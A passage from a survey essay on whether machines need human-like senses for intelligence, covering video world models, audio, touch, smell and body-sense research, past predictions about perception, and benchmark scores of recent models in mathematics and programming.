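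Random guessing would get both pictures right in 25 per cent of pairs (½ × ½). Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the best of the 11 generators, averaged 18.3 per cent, with 31.3 on realistic scenes and no more than 5.3 on simulated ones. Scores can fall below chance because a model that always shows the box falling gets only one picture right in each pair and scores zero. The generators showed the same outcome for both pictures in 72 per cent of the realistic pairs and 89 per cent of the simulated ones. Clips with unclear outcomes also counted as wrong.

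When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose to 73.7 per cent. It could often draw the correct outcome without being able to work out what it was. Gemini 4 Argon, a multimodal language model, got 87.3 per cent of the realistic pairs right by answering in words, so the picture contained the necessary information. When it could also write programs to measure the picture, it got 93.3 per cent. Adding a physics simulator to the measurements changed only 4 of 761 predictions. For these questions, the hard part was reading the positions of the objects accurately.

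Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the best generator, the language model and the judges of the clips are all Google's. This hardly weakens the main finding, because it reflects poorly on Google's own generator.

### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun attributes such failures to predicting every pixel, which he considers the wrong task. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. A JEPA hides part of a video, or its future, and predicts an embedding of the missing part (a list of numbers that represents it) rather than its pixels.

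V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built at Meta with LeCun, learns by making this error as small as possible:

error = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the video with patches removed and y is the complete video. The encoder E turns x into embeddings, and the predictor P uses them, along with markers Δ for the positions of the missing patches, to predict the missing embeddings. Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the target embeddings. The bars mean adding up the differences between the prediction and the target, ignoring minus signs. If the prediction for a patch is (2, 5, 1) and the target is (2, 4, 3), the error is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

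The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, like the leaves in LeCun's example. *OmniRAS* (2026) explains that in surgical video these details include smoke and glints of light, and that leaving them out lets the model use its capacity to represent how instruments and tissue are arranged and how they move.

This freedom creates a problem called collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every video, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 guards against this by taking its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training doesn't adjust directly. Even without collapse, a falling error doesn't prove that the system is improving, because the targets also change during training. Researchers therefore have to test the embeddings on another task.

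To plan, a JEPA also needs to predict the effects of actions. The predictor then takes the current embedding e and a possible action a, and produces the next embedding, P(e, a). Feeding the result back in with another action extends the prediction by a step. Planning works roughly like this:

1. The system encodes what the camera shows now, and a picture of the goal.
2. It predicts where several possible sequences of actions would lead.
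3. It compares the final embedding of each sequence with the embedding of the goal.
4. It improves the most promising sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then looks again.

The version of V-JEPA 2 that plans does not generate video of the possible futures it evaluates, which saves a great deal of computing. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating video takes about 4 minutes.

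### What these systems have shown

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained an action predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given pictures of the goal, the resulting model could plan how robot arms in two new laboratories should pick up and place objects. This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn much of what it needs by watching and then needs comparatively little experience of acting.

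Researchers also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which let it answer questions in words. The combined system scored 84.0 per cent on the Perception Test, against 91.4 per cent for the best entry in 2026. It scored only 44.5 per cent on MVP, a test built from pairs of similar videos. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that both videos in a pair come with the same question but opposite answers, and a model must get both right. Guessing would therefore give about 25 per cent.

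In the Physion test, people and models watch the start of a simulated event and predict whether two objects will touch. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 73.2 per cent for the model V-JEPA 2 and 74.2 per cent for people. The model did better than people at predicting linked objects (by 11.8 points) and worse at predicting dominoes (by 10.5). Its usual answer differed from the majority human answer on 26.4 per cent of the videos, while two halves of the human group disagreed with each other on only 4.8 per cent. The 4.8 per cent figure is low partly because each half had about 50 people, whose individual mistakes largely cancelled out. The model also had help that people didn't, because Li and colleagues trained a small network on about 8,000 labelled examples to turn its embeddings into answers.

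The 2026 successors mostly improve the method. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, prevents collapse with a single extra term that keeps the embeddings spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with more than a billion in V-JEPA 2's encoder, and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, and its prediction error rises when something physically implausible happens. But its tasks are simple control problems in two and three dimensions, far less complex than the events on a busy street. V-JEPA 2.1 changes the training so that the model also learns from individual patches and from several layers of the encoder. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier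 planning results as "promising yet still limited".

LeCun has been cautious about when human-level systems will arrive. Observer reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In June, LeCun said of human-level systems, "It's not going to happen next year."

### Can language models learn the same physics?

The failures of video generators are consistent with LeCun's criticism of predicting pixels, but the model that succeeded on the same pictures, Gemini 4 Argon, is a multimodal language model, the kind of system he thinks is the wrong starting point. If such models can already work out whether a box will fall, they may acquire the physical knowledge that LeCun wants machines to learn from video, and a separate architecture may be unnecessary. Luo and colleagues didn't test a JEPA, so nobody knows whether one would have done better.

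Luo and colleagues also moved objects in simulated scenes gradually past the tipping point. When Argon answered directly, it was right on 74.2 per cent of these pictures, but on only 38 per cent of those nearest the tipping point, because it tended to predict the event too early. When it used programs to measure the pictures, its accuracy rose above 99 per cent. So the model could apply the relevant physics but was poor at judging small distances by sight, which is a different weakness from the one LeCun describes.

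A model might also answer correctly from what it has read about how the world usually works, without following what a video shows. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) tested this with simulated videos in which gravity, friction or bounciness could be abnormal. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 36.7 per cent with the questions alone to 55.9 with frames from the videos. It fell to 43.8 when the frames were out of order, so the model was using the motion, though far from reliably. When the physics was abnormal, Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, still most often answered that it was normal, in effect relying more on what it had learned from text than on the video.

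Neither JEPAs nor multimodal language models has a clear lead in everyday physics, on the evidence from 2026. JEPAs learn without captions and use less computation to plan. Multimodal language models can answer a much wider range of questions, and tools partly make up for their poor measurement. A model like Argon trained on pictures as well as text, so it is hard to say where it learned its physics, and its success doesn't show that text alone is enough.

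### Why Astra can learn a game but misread a room

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how few actions this takes. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

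The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The 37-point difference therefore mostly reflects how well Astra could keep track of what it had already worked out. When run at its highest reasoning effort with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

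Astra's notes show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. These notes amount to a symbolic world model, since Astra could use them to predict what a move would do. Astra built this model during the game rather than from a million hours of video.

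Astra can learn how an unfamiliar world works, yet it scored only 53.6 per cent on everyday scenes. This is probably partly because the games can be described exactly. A player is at position (24, 20) and faces west, and no other detail matters. With a photograph, the system has to work out how far a man is from a light bulb and which details are relevant. The box experiment supports this explanation, since Argon rarely went wrong once it had exact measurements. But the distance that mattered in that experiment was visible in the picture, whereas the depth of the light bulb had to be inferred. Current systems can sometimes handle depth, as the best one in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison came within five points of people on three-dimensional spatial reasoning.

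Astra could also experiment in the games. If it wasn't sure whether a block would move, it could push it and find out. In these tests, it can't move the light bulb or ask the woman in the meeting what she is doing, and it gets no feedback when an answer is wrong. People have the same limits when they look at a photograph, but they have spent their lives moving around rooms and dealing with one another. The argument for embodiment is most plausible here, though the results don't show that a body is the only way to get such knowledge.

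The games also have a small number of fixed rules. ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Understanding an everyday scene might require knowing how queues work, how a chain hangs when it pulls a plough, or what a dropped handkerchief means. A model may have read about all of these and still fail to notice which one applies.

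Astra succeeded at learning a new system of rules even though it lacked an ordinary person's grasp of everyday scenes. This counts against one version of the requirement claim, that such learning depends on that grasp. But OpenAI trained Astra on images, so its success doesn't show that a machine could do the same without sight.

Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving Astra written descriptions of the scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* instead of the pictures. People would write the descriptions without answering the questions. If Astra then scored near 93 per cent, that would mean it fails mainly to extract the facts from the pictures, while a score still near 54 would mean it can't use the facts to answer the questions. Some of the questions would probably work in words, although Guo and colleagues think they wouldn't. For example, a reader who learns that the bulb lights the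 top of the man's head but not his face can work out where it hangs.

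## Hearing, touch, smell, taste and the sense of one's own body

Xie and Alanwar collect rough estimates from the 1980s that put sight at 10 million bits a second, touch at 1 million, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. By these estimates, the other four senses together supply about an eighth as much data as sight. Engineers have neglected them even more than that small share would suggest. Many multimodal models accept sound as well as images, but few accept touch, and hardly any accept smell or taste. If human-level intelligence needs the breadth of human senses, touch, smell and taste must contribute something that text, images and sound don't.

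### From microphone to words

A microphone measures air pressure, typically 16,000 times a second for speech. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes 30 seconds of sound at a time, or 480,000 measurements. It converts them into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. An encoder then turns the spectrogram into 1,500 lists of numbers, 50 for each second. Many audio models use this encoder and pass its output to a language model through a connecting network, much as LLaVA-1.5 does with image patches.

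Whisper first mixes stereo recordings down to one channel. People locate a sound partly from the difference of less than a thousandth of a second between its arrival at one ear and the other. Mixing the channels removes that difference from the recording.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech with transcripts. AudioSet, Google's collection of labelled everyday sounds, has about two million ten-second clips, or less than 6,000 hours. Transcripts also leave out most sounds that aren't words, such as a sigh or a slammed door.

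Machines now transcribe clear English speech at least as accurately as people do. In a 2015 comparison, people transcribing clear audiobook recordings got 5.8 per cent of the words wrong, while Whisper, a later speech recognition model, gets about 2.7 per cent wrong. Strong accents, noisy rooms and languages with few recordings are still harder for machines.

### Tone, music and other sounds

*MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,038 questions about long recordings in 16 languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 79.1 per cent of the questions about what people said, and 55.3 per cent of those about laughter, applause, music or other sounds. The questions about sounds may have been harder, since the two sets differ and there is no human score for comparison. Progress on the questions about sounds has been fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, answered only 26.6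 per cent of them correctly.

Four other tests include human scores. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) covers speech, music, everyday sounds and where sounds come from. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) tests whether models can recognise actions by ear. In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested perception of 12 basic properties of sound, such as pitch, loudness and direction, using differences that people should notice easily. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the categories in *RAIL* from the theory of human abilities behind Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The table gives scores in per cent.

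| Test | Ability | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMAU-Pro* | Speech | 82.3 | 73.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *MMAU-Pro* | Music | 70.5 | 64.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *MMAU-Pro* | Everyday sounds | 78.2 | 51.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *MMAU-Pro* | Location of sounds | 88.2 | 36.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* | Actions, easier questions | 86.4 | 78.0 (Qwen3-Omni) |
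| Sun and colleagues | Basic properties of sound | 91 | 72 (Qwen3-Omni) |
| Jin and colleagues | Auditory processing | 64.0 | 61.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Jin and colleagues | Memory for what was heard | 61.5 | 83.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The gap in music is small partly because people without musical training also find questions about music hard. *AudioCapBench* (2026), which scores written descriptions of recordings out of 10, still found music the hardest category for most models, with a top score of 5.68.

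Jin and colleagues' comparison of auditory processing uses 140 questions, so a difference of three percentage points is about four questions and could be due to chance. One of its tasks also requires absolute pitch, which few people have. Gemini's large lead in memory comes mostly from recalling a short burst of unrelated words that interrupts a conversation, on which it scored 99.4 per cent and people scored 26.5 per cent. The models' clearest weakness is working out where a sound came from, on which none scored above 46 per cent in the full set of questions.

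People also find it easier to compare two sounds than to judge one alone. In Sun and colleagues' tests, listeners picked the louder of two sounds 97 per cent of the time, but correctly classified a single sound as loud or quiet only 77 per cent of the time. Qwen3-Omni showed no such advantage. It judged the echo in a single clip with 83 per cent accuracy, but fell to 52 per cent, close to chance, when it had to compare two clips.

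Sun and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the output of eight audio encoders to test whether the encoders had kept the information. The classifiers averaged at least 60 per cent for every encoder, while most of the complete models scored around 50. Each classifier had only 50 test clips, so 60 per cent on a single property is weak evidence, but each encoder's average covers 1,200 clips. The encoders therefore seem to keep information that the language model does not use, as happened with counting objects in pictures. Longer reasoning rarely helped. One model, asked whether a sound lasted more than 2.4 seconds, wrongly wrote that it had timed the sound at about 2.5 seconds.

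### Hearing the voice or reading the words

Speakers convey much of what they mean by how they sound. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in angry, sad and other voices. From the recording alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model exceeded 22.7 per cent, which is below the 32.6 per cent that always choosing the most common emotion would have scored.

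Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested somewhat newer models with pairs of recordings in which a synthetic voice says the same words in two tones. The model is given one recording and chooses which of two replies suits it. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When it was given both recordings and had to match them to the two replies, it scored 84.3 per cent, so it could evidently distinguish the tones but mostly didn't use them when it had only one recording. A prompt to focus on the speaker's emotion raised the single-recording score to 65.3 per cent. Five people scored between 62 and 100 per cent on a sample of the same task, so some of the recordings were probably unclear.

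Many benchmarks would not expose this weakness. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight open models without sound and found that they kept 60 to 72 per cent of their scores. Some questions can be answered from their text alone, such as one about the source of a "moo sound". These percentages overstate the problem, because guessing also earns points. On one benchmark, the models averaged 68.6 per cent with sound and 44.6 per cent without it, and guessing gives 25 per cent. They therefore kept 65 per cent of their score, but only 45 per cent of the part above guessing (19.6 ÷ 43.6).

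Foo and colleagues also report that, of the questions that did need sound, at most 4.2 per cent on average needed the whole clip. But they count a question as answerable from a fragment if any one fragment leads to the right answer. With five fragments and four options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 76 per cent of the time.

Other evidence, however, suggests that sound gives models information that a transcript leaves out. *GlobeAudio* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 8.7 points lower when it received a transcript instead of the recording, so it was using information from the sound, unless errors in the transcripts explain the loss. Kitashov and colleagues provide a rough measure of how well a transcript can replace sound. They collected 500 questions about sounds in city walks lasting one to three hours. Qwen 3.8 Max, which cannot process audio, scored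 50.6 per cent with the video and a transcript. The best system, which could run signal-processing tools on the recording, scored 86.4 per cent.

Cheap microphones record everything these questions require, but there is too little training data describing tone and noise, and too little training that makes models use this information. This matters for work such as telephone counselling or diagnosing an engine. It is unlikely to limit intelligence in general, because deaf children who grow up with sign language do as well as hearing children on the reasoning tasks described earlier.

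### Touch

Camera-based touch sensors turn pressure into a picture. GelSight, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2009, has a pad of clear gel with a reflective coating. In a typical version, coloured lights shine into the gel from several sides while a camera films the coating from behind. When a key presses into the pad, each slope in the coating reflects a different mix of colours. Software works out the slopes from the colours, then adds them up to get depth. If the coating drops by 0.1 millimetres per millimetre across a 2-millimetre strip, the far edge is 0.2 millimetres deeper. Some versions also have dots on the gel. The dots move when an object pulls the gel sideways, which can be a sign that the object is about to slip.

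The output is an image, so an ordinary image encoder can process it. But the camera takes up space. At 60 frames a second, it also can't capture vibrations faster than 30 a second, whereas fingertips can feel vibrations of several hundred a second.

Pressure-based sensors are thinner and can cover a palm or an arm. They are grids of cells whose electrical resistance or capacitance changes under load. Each cell gives one number, and the grid gives much less detail than a camera. Xie and Alanwar put the number of touch units in the hairless skin of one human hand at about 17,000. Skin also heals, while gel pads wear out.

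Touch data are scarce because people don't upload recordings of what they touch. Someone has to press a sensor against each object, and readings from one sensor design don't transfer well to another. Carolina Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsh*, trained a general touch encoder on about 460,000 tactile images, whereas image models are trained on billions of pictures. Letian Fu and colleagues (2024), in *A Touch, Vision, and Language Dataset for Multimodal Alignment*, paired 44,000 touch readings with photographs and descriptions. GPT-4V, which accepts images but not touch readings, wrote about 90 per cent of the descriptions, so many of them are probably guesses, based on appearance, about how a surface feels.

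No broad test compares machines with people on touch, but machines do well on some narrow tasks. In 2024 Parth Potdar and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a robot that slid a camera-based sensor over braille and read 315 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of most human readers, with about 87 per cent accuracy.

Handling objects is a better test of what touch adds. Sudharshan Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *NeuralFeels*, tracked objects turning in a robot hand, using cameras with and without touch. Touch improved tracking by up to 94 per cent when something blocked most of the camera's view, but it adds less when the camera can see. The two-armed ALOHA robot built by Tony Zhao and colleagues (2023) had cameras but no touch sensors, yet it learned to open a small plastic cup and slot a battery into place with 80 to 90 per cent success.

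Touch is therefore most useful where hands block the view of what they are doing or where force matters more than position, as when a nurse feels for a vein. Fragile sensors, scarce data and, until recently, low demand for robots with dexterous hands all contribute to the gap. The causal form of the requirement claim would need evidence that touch improves reasoning in words, which none of these experiments tested.

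### Smell and taste

In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (2023), the best-known result on machine smell, Brian Lee and colleagues predicted what a molecule smells like from its structure, without using an odour sensor. Their program represents a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. It gives each atom a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of the neighbouring atoms, and combines the lists to estimate how well labels such as "fruity" or "musty" apply. They trained it on about 5,000 molecules with smell descriptions from fragrance databases.

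Fifteen trained people then rated 400 molecules that were new to the program. For 53 per cent of the molecules the researchers analysed, the program came closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist did. This is a success, though averaging reduces individual differences, which suits a program that learned general descriptions.

Someone has to tell the program which molecule is present. A kitchen contains hundreds of airborne compounds in unknown amounts, and their smells don't simply add up. One can mask another, and some smells change with concentration. Indole, for instance, smells of flowers when dilute and of faeces when strong. Gary Tom and colleagues (*From Molecules to Mixtures*, 2025) extended the method to predict how similar two mixtures smell, but their model also starts from a list of ingredients.

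Osmo, a company that grew out of this research, announced in 2024 that it had reproduced the scent of a fresh plum. A laboratory instrument separated and identified the compounds in the scent, and a machine mixed a copy. This process includes the sensing step, but the result is the company's own claim, and a household robot couldn't carry the instrument.

An electronic nose is a portable device with a set of gas sensors, often a few dozen or fewer, while people have about 400 kinds of smell receptor. Each sensor reacts to many gases, so software has to recognise an odour from the pattern of responses across all the sensors. The pattern for a given odour drifts as the sensors age and the humidity changes. Alexander Vergara and colleagues (2012) exposed 16 sensors to six gases over three years, and classifiers trained on early readings did worse on later ones.

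Speed is less of a problem for machine smell than it was. Nik Dennler and colleagues (2024) built an electronic nose that recognised puffs of odour lasting tens of milliseconds. Data on smell remain scarce, even compared with the limited data on touch. *New York Smells* (2025) presents about 7,000 pairs of a smell-sensor reading and a picture, collected in ordinary indoor and outdoor places. It reports covering some 70 times as many objects as earlier collections.

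Electronic tongues work on the same principle in liquids, using electrodes or transistors that react to dissolved substances. In 2024 a team at Pennsylvania State University used graphene sensors to detect watered-down milk and to tell drinks apart. Accuracy exceeded 95 per cent when a neural network chose which features of the signal to use. This is still far from human tasting, because the device does not indicate whether a soup is good and much of what people call taste is smell.

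Sensors and data for smell both fall short, partly because demand is weak. Factories and airports buy detectors that work well for particular gases, and few buyers need a machine that can smell everything.

### Joints, balance and internal states

Machines sense joint position more precisely than people do. Encoders in a robot's joints measure angles to a small fraction of a degree, while people misjudge the angle of a joint by a degree or more. On an arm 70 centimetres long, an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the hand by 12 millimetres, and an error of a hundredth of a degree moves it by about 0.1 millimetres. For balance, robots carry accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure much the same things as the inner ear. These readings are numbers, so a control program can use them directly. Robot recordings usually include them, and Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection from 2023,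 has over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

Body senses alone can be enough for walking over rough ground. Joonho Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, built a controller that let a four-legged robot cross mud, snow and rubble without cameras. The controller estimated what the ground was like from how the robot's legs moved.

Robots also measure battery charge, motor temperature and electrical current. A robot can return to its charger when its battery is low, as a hungry animal looks for food, and its arm can pull back when the current spikes, as a person's does from pain. These similarities in function don't show that the robot feels anything. The robot's responses are also much simpler, since hunger changes what a person notices, remembers and will risk, while a low battery usually triggers one routine that a programmer wrote.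 Nausea, itching and breathlessness have no close counterpart because robots lack the organs involved. Engineers could simulate such states, as proponents of internal embodiment suggest, but so far there is little commercial reason to.

### Minds and jobs

People who lack these senses provide evidence about whether intelligence needs them. James Cox and colleagues (2006) described members of three families from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain because of mutations in a single gene. They had repeatedly injured themselves, but their intelligence appeared normal. Jan Weiss and colleagues (2011) found that people with mutations in the same gene also cannot smell. Ian Waterman lost touch and the sense of limb position below the neck at 19. He taught himself to move again by watching his limbs, and his thinking was unaffected. But he had grown up with both senses, so his case doesn't show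 that a mind could develop without them.

Jobs depend on these senses more than thinking does, but a machine can often do the job with a different instrument. A cook pokes a steak to see whether it is done, but a thermometer is more reliable. Tasting for seasoning is harder to replace, because a salt meter measures only salt and the cook needs to know whether people will like the dish. A machine would have to learn that from many people's reactions. In repair work, a multimeter and a thermal camera detect faults that no human sense can, but loosening a rusted bolt behind a pipe still depends on feeling it start to give. Nursing has the fewest substitutes for these senses. To lift a frail patient, a machine must sense force over much of its body and notice from a catch in the patient's voice that the grip hurts.

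## What past predictions and systems in use show

Since the 1940s, researchers have predicted how hard perception would be for machines, and the accuracy of those predictions tests the difficulty claim. Systems in use test the requirement claim. Some do expert work in mathematics and programming although they see worse than people, and others, such as driverless cars, do work that depends on perception.

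### Turing's two routes

In 1948 Alan Turing described a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels, and said that building it was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. But he thought this approach was too slow and impractical, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. He proposed starting instead with a "brain" more or less without a body, and trying it on games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

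Two years later, Turing (1950) was less decided. He wrote that many people would begin with an abstract activity such as chess, but that one could also give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both. He wasn't much concerned about a machine without eyes or legs, because Helen Keller's education had shown that a teacher and pupil only need some way to communicate in both directions.

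Turing also guessed that most of the brain's storage holds visual impressions, and that a machine with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage could pass for a person in a typed conversation, "at any rate against a blind man". His estimate was too low, since models that converse well usually take up several gigabytes. But he was right that conversation doesn't need a store of visual memories, as text-only models had shown by 2022.

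### A summer project and a paradox

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a summer's work on vision for a group of student programmers. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) proposed to build only "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell this as a plan to solve vision in one summer. By the end of July the program was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, on a plain background. In August it was to handle objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

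Even this modest plan was decades too early, because programs became good at recognising everyday objects in ordinary photographs only around 2012. General-purpose models can now do everything on Papert's list. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 per cent at detecting objects and 81.3 per cent at dividing a picture into regions. Programs built for those tasks scored 78.4 and 77.0 per cent.

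One memo about summer jobs isn't enough to show what the whole field expected, but other researchers made bolder predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

By the 1980s some roboticists had concluded that perception and movement were harder to give machines than reasoning, contrary to what their colleagues assumed. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. His explanation was that the brain's sensory and motor regions hold the results of a billion years of evolutionary experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people haven't had time to get good at it.

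In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) based a research programme on the same history. Fish and other vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, while people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He therefore proposed building intelligence starting with perception, using sensors and motors connected directly to the world.

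His robot Allen shows how this worked. The bottom layer of its program treated each sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle and added the pushes together to get a direction. A second layer made Allen wander, choosing a new direction every 10 seconds or so, and a third made it head for distant places. The lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided people on the way.

Brooks considered the opposite reading of the timeline, that symbols were the crucial invention because evolution sped up once they existed. He rejected it because robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than robots like his. That was good evidence about robots in 1990. But he also concluded that typed input and output were "no longer of interest", and systems that learned from text later came much closer to human-level reasoning than anything built on Allen's design.

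### A law or a choice of examples?

Moravec's observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is the best-known support for the difficulty claim. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested it and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Researchers, he says, ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ.

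A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with 250 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. If researchers overlook 90 per cent of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, 50 of those remain, along with all 500 that are easy for one and hard for the other. Moravec's pattern then holds for 500 of the 550 tasks that researchers discuss, or 91 per cent.

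Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. The programs Moravec had in mind solved problems whose rules were complete, such as stacking blocks, but failed on others. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which the paradox counts as hard for machines. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind this advance already existed when Moravec published his book.

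This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law, but it doesn't fully answer the claim about difficulty. Selection can explain why most discussion is about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. But researchers did choose to work on machine vision, and selection doesn't explain why they expected it so much sooner than it arrived.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tries to derive predictions from the evolutionary account. He points out that a skill isn't hard for machines just because it is old. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. To be hard for machines, a skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, as sight and movement did. He argues that people differ little in skills that natural selection has strongly favored. Nearly everyone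 walks well, while the best mathematicians are many times more productive than the typical one. People tend to call a task hard when few are good at it, which is why mathematics looks harder than walking.

From this he predicted in December 2024 that machines would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and some management before car repair, plumbing or surgery. Events since then mostly fit, although machines were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when he wrote. Driving fits less well, because it depends heavily on sight, yet driverless cars were in service before machines could do much research. One reason may be that drivers use their hands for little except steering, while plumbers have to handle thousands of differently shaped things. If so, perception and dexterity should be considered separately.

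### Sceptics who were wrong

Other predictions overestimated how hard a task would be to automate. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complex to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that its cars were driving themselves on public roads in California, though with safety drivers on board.

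In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Text-only models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Their answers count against a prediction of "never", although one question is a small sample and some of the models may have read about his example by then.

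People have therefore misjudged difficulty in both directions. Most of the famous errors about sight and movement were too optimistic, as the difficulty claim would suggest. But researchers struggled with one problem for 45 years and then made rapid progress, so past difficulty is a poor guide to how much time remains. Narayanan warns that past difficulty therefore gives false comfort about robots.

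### Expert work with little perception

GPT-6 Astra is still worse than people at counting, recognising objects and understanding everyday scenes. It compares much better with people in mathematics and programming. The table shows some of its percentage scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, alongside those of OpenAI's previous model and whichever Claude model did best.

| Test | Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model |
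|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Changes to software projects | 53.3 | 47.5 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 64.6 | 22.4 | 52.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 57.2 | Not given | 65.0 |

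OpenAI published these figures to launch a product. It reports each model's highest score at any level of effort, and it ran its own models in a research setting, where they may behave differently from the versions customers get. On FrontierCode, it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code, though it says it didn't tune those instructions for the test. OpenAI also paid for much of the original FrontierMath problem set, which gives it a closer connection to that benchmark than its competitors have. However, its table includes several tests on which Astra didn't get the highest score.

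Proofs are better evidence than scores because mathematicians can check them. OpenAI released two with Astra, both about gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. Astra also helped improve a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps. It is unclear how much the people involved contributed, though OpenAI published shortened versions of the model's reasoning along with the proofs.

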